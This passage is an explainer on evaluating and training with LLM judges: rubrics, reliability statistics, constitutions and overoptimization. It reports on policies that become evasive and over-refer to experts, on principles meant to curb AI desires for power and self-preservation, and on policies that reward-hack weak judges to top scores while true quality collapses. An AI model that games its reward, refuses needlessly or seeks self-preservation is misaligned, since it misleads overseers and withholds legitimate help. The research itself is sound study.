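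An experiment in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a judge applies the criterion it is given. It uses 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a test of health advice with written grading criteria. The researchers kept each conversation and answer the same but reversed the criterion, which also reversed the correct verdict. For example, if the original criterion rewarded advice to see a doctor, the reversed version would penalise it. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases with answers by Gemma and 32.2% with answers by Llama. Mistral 7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but these are unlikely to explain most of the failures. The judge's verdicts may have depended more on its overall assessment of an answer than on the criterion.

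Chen and colleagues say they were the first to measure sensitivity in judges, but *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) had described a test suite a few months earlier that combined edits that should flip a verdict with paraphrases and reformatting that shouldn't. A similar tool, *MAWILE* (2026), was used to compare judges on several tasks. The more accurate judges were often better at detecting real deterioration but not necessarily more robust to irrelevant edits, which fits the view that S and R are separate qualities.

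All these tests depend on someone thinking of the right edits. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for biases. A large model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to exploit a known bias, such as a preference for length. If the judge then picks that answer, it is asked to explain its choice, and the large model checks the explanations for signs of other biases. The researchers then test each candidate bias on JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. They found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges, including a preference for novel information.

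Those counts are probably too high. A candidate counted as a real bias if it raised the judge's error rate at all, and chance alone would do that for about half of harmless rewrites. The average effects are more convincing. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 41.7% of the original pairs and 52.5% of the rewritten ones. Lai and colleagues also used the method to build a harder version of JudgeBench, on which four out of five strong judges did no better than guessing. But they designed those pairs to mislead judges, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary answers.

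### Answer keys that a surface-only predictor can match

Most teams check a judge more simply, by measuring how often it agrees with a public set of labelled pairs. Chen and colleagues tested how well these labels can be predicted without using the meaning of the answers. They trained three simple classifiers. One used only the length of an answer, another used counts of features such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and a third used short strings of characters. The table shows the accuracy of the best one on four public sets. A fifth set, HelpSteer2, has separate ratings instead of pairs.

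| Label set | Surface-only accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

RewardBench was designed to prevent judges from scoring well just by preferring longer answers, but it overcorrects, so always choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of its pairs. RM-Bench does best because it presents every pair at three levels of style, so style is little help in identifying the correct answer.

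The result for MT-Bench is harder to interpret because its labels are people's votes. The voters may have been swayed by length and formatting, or the better answers may really have been longer. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that human preferences correlate with length and style, and that the correlation is stronger in the predictions of models trained on those preferences. Training can therefore exaggerate a tendency in the human labels.

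An answer key is most predictable when the labels depend on where the answers came from. On a dataset that some of the same researchers had built this way, the surface-only predictor was right 99.6% of the time. In *Style over Substance* (2026), a study of preferences between descriptions of emotions, a simple classifier was 99.5% accurate at identifying which of seven systems had written a description. A predictor given only the two systems' names and the descriptions' lengths matched trained judges with 7 billion parameters. The Olmo 3 pairs in which the larger model's answer is always preferred have labels of this kind, so a reward model could learn them by recognising a writing style.

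To measure how much a label set can reveal about a judge, Chen and colleagues propose its validation power:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − surface-only agreement with the labels

with both figures corrected for chance. When the difference is near zero, a judge that reads only the surface can match the labels as well as a person does, so even the highest agreement shows nothing about its grasp of content.

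The strongest judges, however, must be responding to content as well as surface features. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 94.3% of RewardBench's labels and 95.6% of JudgeBench's. Surface features predict only 62% of the RewardBench labels, so they can't account for Claude's agreement.

The more serious problem is that the test pairs may rarely cover something the judge is bad at. Suppose the correct label depends on spotting overclaiming in only 5% of the pairs. A judge that guesses on those and gets everything else right will score about 97.5%. The overall score would not reveal the weakness, but training could reinforce it if the policy's answers often differ in how much they claim.

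Raw agreement also includes matches that would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues report a kappa of only about 0.48 for judges with 85% agreement on MT-Bench, so correcting for chance can't explain the whole drop. Their percentages leave out pairs that people called ties, but the kappas probably include them, so the low values may also reflect the judges' difficulty in recognising ties.

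A judge's rank on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues also found almost no length bias on MT-Bench, with correlations below 0.011 between the difference in answer length and the verdict. This is surprising because other studies have often found that judges favour longer answers. The result may depend on their use of a single judging prompt.

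### What counts as a harmful answer

Tests of harmlessness judges mostly concern whether an answer to a dangerous request actually does harm. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request, and useful for carrying it out. It includes twelve answers to each harmful prompt. Four are harmful, three are safe (a refusal, a warning and a redirection), three are about something else, and two are useless. One useless answer repeats the request, and the other promises help without giving any, as in "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide".

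A judge gets no credit for a prompt unless it scores every harmful answer above every safe one. If it does, the credit is

- 1 if every harmful answer also beats all the irrelevant and useless ones
- 0.75 if the lowest-scoring harmful answer ties with the best of them
- 0.5 if it scores below the best of them

With GPT-4o as the judge, the best of four widely used judging prompts scored 0.750. A judge that recognised safe answers perfectly and called everything else harmful would get the same score. ROUGE, a decades-old method that counts words shared with a reference answer, reached 0.823. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because only ROUGE had a harmful answer to compare with. A team labelling new prompts usually has no such reference.

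GPT-4o's main weakness was overrating the harm of empty promises, meaning answers that agree to a harmful request but give no real help. It gave these answers an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1 even with a prompt that included an explicit instruction to treat them as safe. For a request about stealing a neighbour's puppy, it gave an empty promise a score of 1 and an answer that described real methods a score of 0.667.

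The criteria made a large difference for other answers. On one prompt's five-point scale, answers that merely repeated the request averaged 4.66, higher than the 4.01 for some harmful answers that began with a refusal and then complied. Under another prompt, which counted answers without specific information as refusals, the repetitions averaged only 0.015 out of 1. When Yang and colleagues wrote their three criteria into the prompt, the overall score rose to 0.786, but the judge still often failed on empty promises.

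These tests suit people who want to know whether an attack on a model has succeeded, but the same ranking can be wrong for training. Although an empty promise gives an attacker nothing, a developer might prefer the policy to refuse, because a model that starts with "Sure, here is" may go on to comply. A judge that rates the promise as worse than a refusal may be applying a different definition of harm, and whether that is an error depends on what the team wants to train.

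Judges also disagree with one another about harm. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports kappas between 0.47 and 0.66 for pairs of automated safety judges, although the judges showed similar trends when averaged over many answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds fairly high agreement on violence and extremism and low agreement on operational misuse. For misuse, the judges' labels often match but kappa is low because one label is so common. If two judges each call 95% of answers safe, they will match on 90.5% by chance alone, so a match rate of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16. A single agreement figure for "harmlessness" can therefore hide categories in which the judges hardly agree beyond chance.

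### When people disagree

Disagreement among people limits how often a judge can match their labels. If 60% of well-informed readers prefer answer A, a judge that always chooses A will match a randomly picked reader 60% of the time, and no judge can do better.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on three software tasks, including rating commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. Six people rated how well each message described the change, on a scale from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score for only 8.5% of messages. Ratings on that question and on how well a message explained the reason for the change differed by two points or more for nearly half the messages.

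Researchers usually combine such ratings into one label and measure how often the judge agrees with it. This can make a judge look better than people even when it isn't. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. Two raters will agree with each other 58% of the time. A judge that is also right 70% of the time will agree with the majority of three raters 61% of the time, because the majority is right more often than any one rater. The judge therefore appears three points better than the raters, although it is equally accurate.

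To compare judges and people by the same standard, He and colleagues held out one rater at a time and measured how well that person agreed with the combined label of the others. The best judge from each of the original studies did worse than people on all three tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those judges.

Some judges still appeared to beat people on the most disputed items, but this doesn't show better judgment. These items were chosen because the raters disagreed, which guarantees low agreement between those raters, while the judge played no part in the choice. When the researchers put a held-out person in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that person also seemed to beat the others.

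*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) examines items that are ambiguous or on which people disagree for good reasons. When each item's ratings are combined into a single label, the judge that agrees most with those labels may be a poor choice. In the worst case, the judge chosen this way performed 34% worse than one chosen by methods that allow for disagreement. This supports keeping soft labels in preference training where people are split.

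### Reliability figures that describe the test

Human labels are expensive, so some teams test judges with statistics from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires. Several of these statistics need no answer key. One is KR-20, which measures how consistently the questions on a test rank the people who take it. For a language-model judge, the answers being judged replace the people, and checklist items replace the questions.

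*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, doesn't measure how well a judge marks. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against checklists of ten points each. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every point was known. Haiku was wrong on 4.72% of points. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have appeared about as reliable as Haiku.

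KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with Haiku's error rate held constant, it rose from 0.01 when answers were about equally good to 0.68 when they varied widely. Clustered errors can also raise it. Randomly spread errors at Haiku's rate would have lowered KR-20 to 0.470, but Haiku's errors were concentrated on certain questions and answers, which happened to bring it back up.

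Zhu found similar problems with two other statistics that look like measures of accuracy. Haiku's pass-or-fail decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the pass mark, but their dependability index, one of the two statistics, was 0.52 to 0.74. Even a perfect judge scored only 0.54 to 0.68.

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires correct labels for at least some answers. With such labels, Zhu could report which errors the judge made, which is more useful than a coefficient. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points that an answer had left out but rejected only 0.1% of those it had included. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, and a team could rewrite those five.

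A team without correct labels can still test a judge by varying its instructions and checking whether its scores change. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) does this with typos, line breaks and synonyms. However, Zhu warns that any reliability ratio calculated from the results also depends on how varied the answers are.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

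A team with a few human labels can use them to correct the judge's overall results. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a team wants to know what share of a policy's answers is harmless, and every label is 1 for harmless or 0 for harmful:

corrected share = judge's share on all answers − average of (judge's label − human label) on the sample

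Suppose the judge labels 70% of 10,000 answers harmless. People label another 200 answers, of which the judge wrongly labels 24 harmless and 8 harmful. It has overestimated the harmless share by 16 out of 200, or 8 percentage points, so the corrected figure is 62%. If the human labels are right and the sample is representative, the correction removes the bias on average.

The corrected estimate is still uncertain. In this example, its 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points either way, compared with 6.7 points for the 200 human labels alone. The 10,000 judge labels reduce the margin only modestly because the judge is wrong on 16% of the sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a related correction can also beat human labels alone when the judge is accurate enough.

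*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference can do worse than ordinary statistics when human labels are very scarce. The software it introduces doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels. Fifteen labels are enough to run the calculation but don't guarantee a useful answer.

A correction can also fail when a team uses one human sample to compare several models, a risk that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines. Suppose a judge overrates its own family's answers by 10 points and another model's by 2. A shared correction of 6 points leaves the first model 4 points too high and the second 4 points too low, so the comparison is off by 8 points. This is a realistic problem because judges can favour their own family's answers. Even a separate sample for each model can mislead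 if the labelled answers differ from the ones the team is now testing.

The more basic limitation for preference training is that the method corrects an average and can't identify which labels are wrong. Xia and colleagues' corrected loss has the same form, so it has the same limitation.

### What to record, and what happens on new cases

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for anyone who uses a judge. Its 45 questions are divided among five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, the trial versions, the final set-up and the evaluation. Some questions are about the construct, such as what the criteria miss, whose values they contain, and whether anyone should evaluate the construct at all. Others are about tuning, such as which prompts the team tried, whether it changed the criteria afterwards, and when it decided to stop. The completed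 cards let other researchers see where a high agreement figure came from, but they don't make the judge valid.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated the quality of code from 1 to 5. Wahi adjusted its prompt on 15 code directories until it gave exactly the same score as human engineers on 80% of them. With the same prompt, agreement on the full set of 54 directories was only 51.9%.

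The obvious explanation for the drop is that the tuning had fitted the prompt to those 15 directories. If they were part of the full set and their scores didn't change, the judge agreed on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of the drop may also reflect disagreement between two models, because engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories. A second language model, which Wahi had tuned to match the engineers, scored the other 39. Chance may also have contributed, since 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 96%.

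Wahi also tried to improve the judge over six rounds on the full set. Stricter definitions, rules for particular faults and instructions to check its reasoning didn't help, and agreement fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Asking for the explanation before the score then raised agreement to 51.9%. That gain was only five directories, measured on the same 54 that had guided the earlier changes. To find out how good the final prompt is, people would have to score new directories not used in the tuning.

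## Written principles and rubrics in place of one broad question

A judge asked only which of two answers is more helpful must use its own definition of "helpful". Developers can supply more of that definition by giving the judge a general principle or a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria to check one at a time.

### One medical question, three instructions

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) published thousands of medical questions, each with a rubric, in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In one question, a patient weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis (far too much acid in the blood), and the user asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction. The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous.

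Suppose a policy writes two answers. Answer A quotes the patient's blood values, says that such severe acidosis needs caution, works through the formula, and recommends all 780 mEq. Answer B recommends about 150 mEq and explains that correcting fully at once could overshoot, but shows no calculation.

A judge told only to pick the more helpful answer could easily choose A, which is longer and looks more thorough. A general principle, such as preferring what a person who cares about the patient would say, would lead the judge to B only if it already knows that 780 mEq is too much. The same principle could also lead it to prefer a third answer that gives no dose and refers the user to a specialist.

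The published rubric is much more specific.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the working, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | in part | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | yes | no |
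| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | no | yes |

The weights for essential, important and optional criteria, and for pitfalls (mistakes an answer earns credit for avoiding), come from Gunjal and colleagues. An answer's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight, 5.3. B scores 2.6 / 5.3, or 0.49. A's score depends on how the judge reads the fourth criterion. A scores 0.38 if a strict judge gives no credit because A never mentions a reduced dose, but it wins with 0.51 if a lenient judge gives credit for the working.

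So even a detailed rubric can give a higher score to the answer with the dangerous dose. No criterion rules out recommending 780 mEq, and an answer that recommends it can make up the lost credit by quoting the patient's values. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which deals with questions about images, describes a stricter rule: one confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for everything else. Answer A would then score zero for not mentioning the risk of overcorrection. But under this rule, a single mistaken verdict can also wipe out a good answer's score.

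### General principles against specific ones

Anthropic compared two kinds of principle in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. The researchers wanted to discourage a chat model from expressing five traits: desires for power, self-preservation, self-replication and an identity of its own, and a preference for risk. They wrote four specific principles for each trait and nine general ones about the good of humanity, such as choosing the response that "someone who deeply loves humanity" would prefer.

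In the cleanest comparison, a judge labelled the same pairs of answers with each set of principles, and the researchers trained a 175-billion-parameter preference model on each set of labels. They then tested whether the models scored replies without the traits higher. The general principles did nearly as well as the specific ones for some traits. They did worst on an AI's claims to have its own identity, where the preference model chose the better reply only about 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that this trait is less connected to what is good for humanity. The general principles also seemed to work only at the largest size, as performance rose sharply between 52 and 175 billion parameters.

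With a broader set of questions, the general principles produced a preference model that also recognised ordinary harm well. On 500 pairs where four crowdworkers had agreed on the less harmful reply, it did better than a model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

General principles alone worked less well for training a policy. After about 250 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy became evasive and started referring people to human experts. Adding 97,706 human comparisons for helpfulness prevented this. The resulting policy was nearly as helpful and harmless as one trained with the original 16 principles and the same helpfulness data.

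The general approach leaves the model to interpret what is good for humanity, which the researchers call a "potentially huge problem". They expect its interpretation to depend on the pretraining data and to vary with culture, language and era. Specific principles leave less to interpret, but whoever writes them has to anticipate each problem.

### Long constitutions and their side effects

Anthropic's current constitution covers far more than the original 16 principles, and one research team has broken it down into 211 separate values. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. Developers train such values into models with several techniques, including Constitutional AI, human feedback and training aimed at a model's character, according to *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). AI labels are therefore only one way for a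 constitution to influence a model.

Liu and colleagues tested whether training a model on one value from a long list changes how it treats the others. They selected 66 testable values from Anthropic's constitution. For 49 of them, they collected 4,000 preference pairs in which one answer clearly fitted the value better, and used DPO to train a separate copy of a model on each set. They repeated this with four base models. They then gave the trained models scenarios in which two values conflicted, and a language model scored how far each action supported a given value.

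Let a be a model's average support for a value before training and a′ its support afterwards. The effect is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if support rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls

For example, a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the remaining gap and gives 0.5, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

Comparing the descriptions of values in a constitution would barely help developers predict these side effects, because the similarity of two descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. The best predictors, which used the model's internal activations as it applied the values, reached 0.45. Training on a whole constitution may have different effects from training on one value at a time, but a constitution that looks coherent to its writers could still contain values that interfere with one another in training.

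### From criteria to a reward

Rubrics avoid some of this vagueness by listing what a good answer to one prompt should contain. Writing them by hand for tens of thousands of prompts would be expensive, so language models usually write them. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science prompts, averaging 7.5 criteria each. The models worked from reference answers, which stood in for expert guidance. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models propose criteria and a second step merges them. Code checks the criteria that have an exact answer, such as a time or an option letter, and a judge assesses the rest.

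There are two main ways to turn the verdicts into a score. The first is the weighted sum from the bicarbonate example:

score = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Some teams give undesirable features negative weights instead. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula in which an answer that avoids such a feature earns the absolute value of its weight, which has the same effect as Gunjal and colleagues' positively worded pitfalls. The second way is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score from 1 to 10. This worked better for Gunjal and colleagues, but it hides more of why an answer scored well.

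Qwen2.5-7B, the policy, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini scored them. The researchers used these scores directly in reinforcement learning, without making preference pairs. In one experiment, they trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The table compares a single overall score with rubrics written by a model, with and without a reference answer.

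| HealthBench score | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single overall score | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Rubrics added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. Letting the judge see a reference answer when it gave an overall score helped about as much as a rubric written without a reference answer, so a good part of the benefit may come from telling the judge what a correct answer contains. Rubrics written by people led to a score of 34.8%, slightly below the score from model-written rubrics that drew on reference answers.

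HealthBench somewhat favours this method. It grades answers against physicians' rubrics, so the test has the same form as the training, and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, is a more independent test. The relative gain over a single overall score was 7% on GPQA-Diamond and up to 31% on HealthBench.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested the judges directly. They altered answers that medical practitioners had approved, then checked whether a judge scored the original or the altered version higher. Rubrics improved accuracy for judges of every size, and small judges gained the most. This is good evidence that breaking up the question helps a judge, at least when someone has already worked out what the answer should contain.

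The weighting mattered less than the bicarbonate example might suggest. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and leaving out the pitfalls didn't change it. The researchers suspect that the model-written pitfalls were too vague to penalise bad answers, because writing a good one requires anticipating the policy's mistakes.

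### What a rubric leaves out

One of the published science questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence about ethanol and benzene, but the rubric has seven criteria, so the model that wrote the rubric must have come up with most of them itself. One criterion gives credit for explaining how "immulcifiers" work, but none gives credit for pointing out the mistake. A judge could therefore apply this rubric perfectly and still teach a policy to go along with a user's error.

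Generic criteria fit every prompt but miss what matters for each one. Gunjal and colleagues found that a policy trained with one fixed list of criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than one trained with prompt-specific rubrics.

Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, found a similar problem with an image model that shows a person wearing a chosen garment. A garment can hang in many acceptable ways, so there is no reference image to write a rubric from. For one long-sleeved dress, 19 of the 37 criteria were generic checks, such as the absence of blur or duplicated limbs, and every image passed them. If all criteria count equally, these checks alone give every image at least 19 / 37, or 0.51, and an image that fails half of the other 18 criteria still scores 0.76. The two highest-scoring images of this dress both had a misaligned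 neckline.

Ikezogwo and colleagues used GPT-5 to count errors, weighted and averaged, for garments photographed flat. Training on rubrics reduced this count from 6.02 to 5.60, but training on a single overall score reduced it to 5.37. In a small human study with 25 sets of images, the error count matched people's favourite image 60% of the time, twice as often as rubrics or an overall score did. The best training result, 5.31, came from having the judge consider specific errors and then score five aspects, such as colour and realism. This suggests that listing faults may work better than listing merits when many answers are acceptable, although the advantage over a single overall score was small.

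### When every answer passes

A rubric that works at the start of training can become useless as the policy improves. Much of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt and learns from how they compare. The update depends on each answer's advantage:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

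If all eight answers in a group score 0.95, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If seven score 0.95 and one scores 0.90, the lower one has an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0.10. One mistaken verdict on a minor criterion can therefore influence training as much as a serious fault.

In the garment study, the judge marked 11% of rubric items as failed in the first five steps of training. This rate fell to 3% when the reward peaked around step 40, so the rubrics had almost stopped separating the images. It then rose to 15% by step 60 and 19% by the end. Ikezogwo and colleagues conclude that the judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality. But the images may also have become worse, since the error count for this policy rose from 5.06 at step 40 to 5.60 at step 60. Telling the two explanations apart would require having the judge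 mark the same images again with the same rubrics.

One response is to update the rubrics during training. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier method that alternates between training the policy and the rubric writer on a fixed schedule. With that method, the share of prompts on which all answers got the same reward stayed around 30% for 800 steps, then rose to 44% by step 1,000. Their own method, RACE, switches between the two when too many prompts have uniformly high rewards.

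In RACE, one Qwen3-8B model writes both the answers and the rubrics for grading them, and a smaller, frozen model uses the rubrics to grade the answers. Chen and colleagues cite Kimi K2, an open-weight model, as an example of using rubric rewards to train for agentic tasks.

When the answers to a prompt get nearly equal rewards, RACE checks whether the answers themselves are nearly the same. If they are, it skips the prompt. If they differ, it treats the rubric as having failed and stores two of the answers, one of them marked as better according to the old rubric. The model later writes new rubrics for the prompt, and each one earns

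reward = new gap / max(|old gap|, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

where the gap is the score of the answer marked better minus the score of the other. Suppose the old rubric gave the two answers 0.92 and 0.90. A new rubric that separates them by 0.05 or more in the same direction gets the full reward, and one that reverses the order gets a negative reward.

This formula rewards a rubric for separating answers, even if it doesn't separate them by quality. The old lead of 0.02 might have been due to chance, and when two answers tie exactly, a fixed rule determines which is marked as better. A new rubric that corrected the order would lose reward, while one that favoured the marked answer for its length could earn the full reward.

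The results suggest the rubrics improved somewhat anyway. On RewardBench 2, a test with known correct answers, the frozen judge scored 49.2 with RACE's rubrics and 46.0 with those of the earlier method. With GPT-5.4 applying the rubrics, the scores were 65.7 and 63.4. The policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the earlier method and 71.0 for fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1. Those benchmarks cover maths, code, reasoning and knowledge, so they are weak evidence of helpfulness in conversation. Some saturation also remained. For about a quarter of prompts, all the answers still received the same reward, though that share stopped rising.

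### Whose standard the judge applies

Even a rubric that reliably separates answers reflects someone's view of what makes a good answer. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three reasons for a developer to rely on an annotator's judgment. The annotator may extend the designers' judgment to cases they don't have time to judge, provide evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide. Each reason calls for different annotators and different checks on them, and each sets different limits on what a language model's verdict can be.

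If annotators are there to apply the designers' judgment, a label is correct when the designers would have given it. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, as aligned to their own preferences, and they generally rejected annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A language model can do this job as well as a person can. It should be tested on how often it agrees with the designers' own labels, and they can overrule it. Anthropic tested its constitutional judge this way, against its researchers' rankings.

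When a verdict is used as evidence, though, designers who disagree with it have a reason to reconsider. A model's verdict on a factual question, such as the right dose of a drug, can be good evidence if the model has a good record on similar questions with known answers. Verdicts can also be evidence of what a community believes, such as whether it finds a joke offensive. If 60% of people do, the accurate label is 0.6. A judge's probability of 0.6 might mean only that the judge is uncertain, so a team would have to compare its probabilities with surveys of real people. High agreement among annotators isn't a sign of quality here, because the aim is to record how much people differ.

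The authority of a judgment depends on who makes it. According to Coyne, a group of annotators can acquire some authority if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developers agree to be bound by its decisions, as if it were a small legislature. Coyne suggests this for political controversies, such as whether a model should take a position or decline to answer. A language model doesn't represent the public this way, even if it predicts the public's opinions accurately. It can apply a decision made by people with authority but can't replace that decision with its own verdict.

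In Constitutional AI, the designers choose the principles, which extends their own judgment. The model draws on its pretraining data to apply them, and Coyne allows that this could count as evidence or "in some sense" as authority. Treating it as authority is hard to reconcile with Coyne's own conditions for authority, because internet text isn't a representative sample of the public and its writers never took on the role of deciding how a chatbot should behave.

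One rubric can mix these roles. In the bicarbonate example, the safe dose is a question of fact, while giving credit for showing the working is a style preference that the developer can settle. Coyne argues that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are each too mixed for a single procedure, and recommends dividing them into narrower questions, each with suitable annotators. Rubrics make this division easier, but somebody still has to choose the weights used to sum the answers into one score.

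Collective Constitutional AI is an attempt to draw the principles from a broader source than the developer. An outside group, chosen to be representative or to have some other claim to legitimacy, writes the constitution, and the judge applies that group's standards. A related method, Inverse Constitutional AI, uses a language model to extract principles from existing human labels. This makes the annotators' standards easier to read but gives the annotators no new authority.

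Even when the public chooses the principles in a constitution, the judge model does much of the interpretation. If the public chooses a principle about respect, the model's pretraining affects what counts as respectful, and the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that training on the principle may shift other values in ways its text doesn't reveal. The developer still chooses the judge, the prompts and how much weight the principle gets relative to helpfulness. Coyne warns that developers may claim to defer to others while keeping most of the control, which can make them seem less responsible for the harm their models do. A group that writes the principles would have more control over what the model learns if it could also inspect and overrule the judge's labels.

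## Training against a judge until its errors are exploited

Researchers usually test a judge on answers written before any model trained against it. Training then pushes the policy toward whatever raises the judge's score, including answers that the judge overrates. A judge that ranks ordinary answers well can therefore be a poor training target. Overoptimization is training that keeps raising the judge's score after real quality has stopped rising. When this happens because the policy exploits a flaw in the judge, researchers also call it reward hacking.

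Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a quirk that makes the judge give it top marks regardless of quality. A test on 1,000 random pairs would include about two such answers, so the quirk could lower the judge's measured accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. But if the judge picks the best of several samples, the chance that an answer with the quirk wins is 0.4% with four samples, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. Reinforcement learning can exploit the quirk with fewer samples, because each time an answer with the quirk earns a reward, the policy becomes more likely to produce another.

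### The curve from reward-model research

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to rate the policy throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard instead of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained much smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a policy against the small models. The policy's scores from the small models kept rising, but its gold score rose at first and then fell.

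The researchers plotted the gold score against how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They measured the distance with the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own answers and is zero before training. With d as its square root, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) when the reward model picks the best of n samples

R = d(α − β log d) with reinforcement learning

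Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors outweigh it. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 samples. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Random errors alone can't easily produce such a decline. If the small model's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then each extra point of score brings on average

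Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of true quality. With equal variances, that is half a point, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may go on rewarding length well past the point where more words help.

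More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence the team allows. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, and so the gain by only about a quarter. The safe amount of drift also grows only with log M. In these experiments the labels came from the gold model itself, so the result doesn't cover labels from a biased judge.

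### The same decline with language-model judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment on open-ended prompts. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained three policies against the small judges. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, most policies eventually got a perfect 9 from them, while the scores from the gold judge collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

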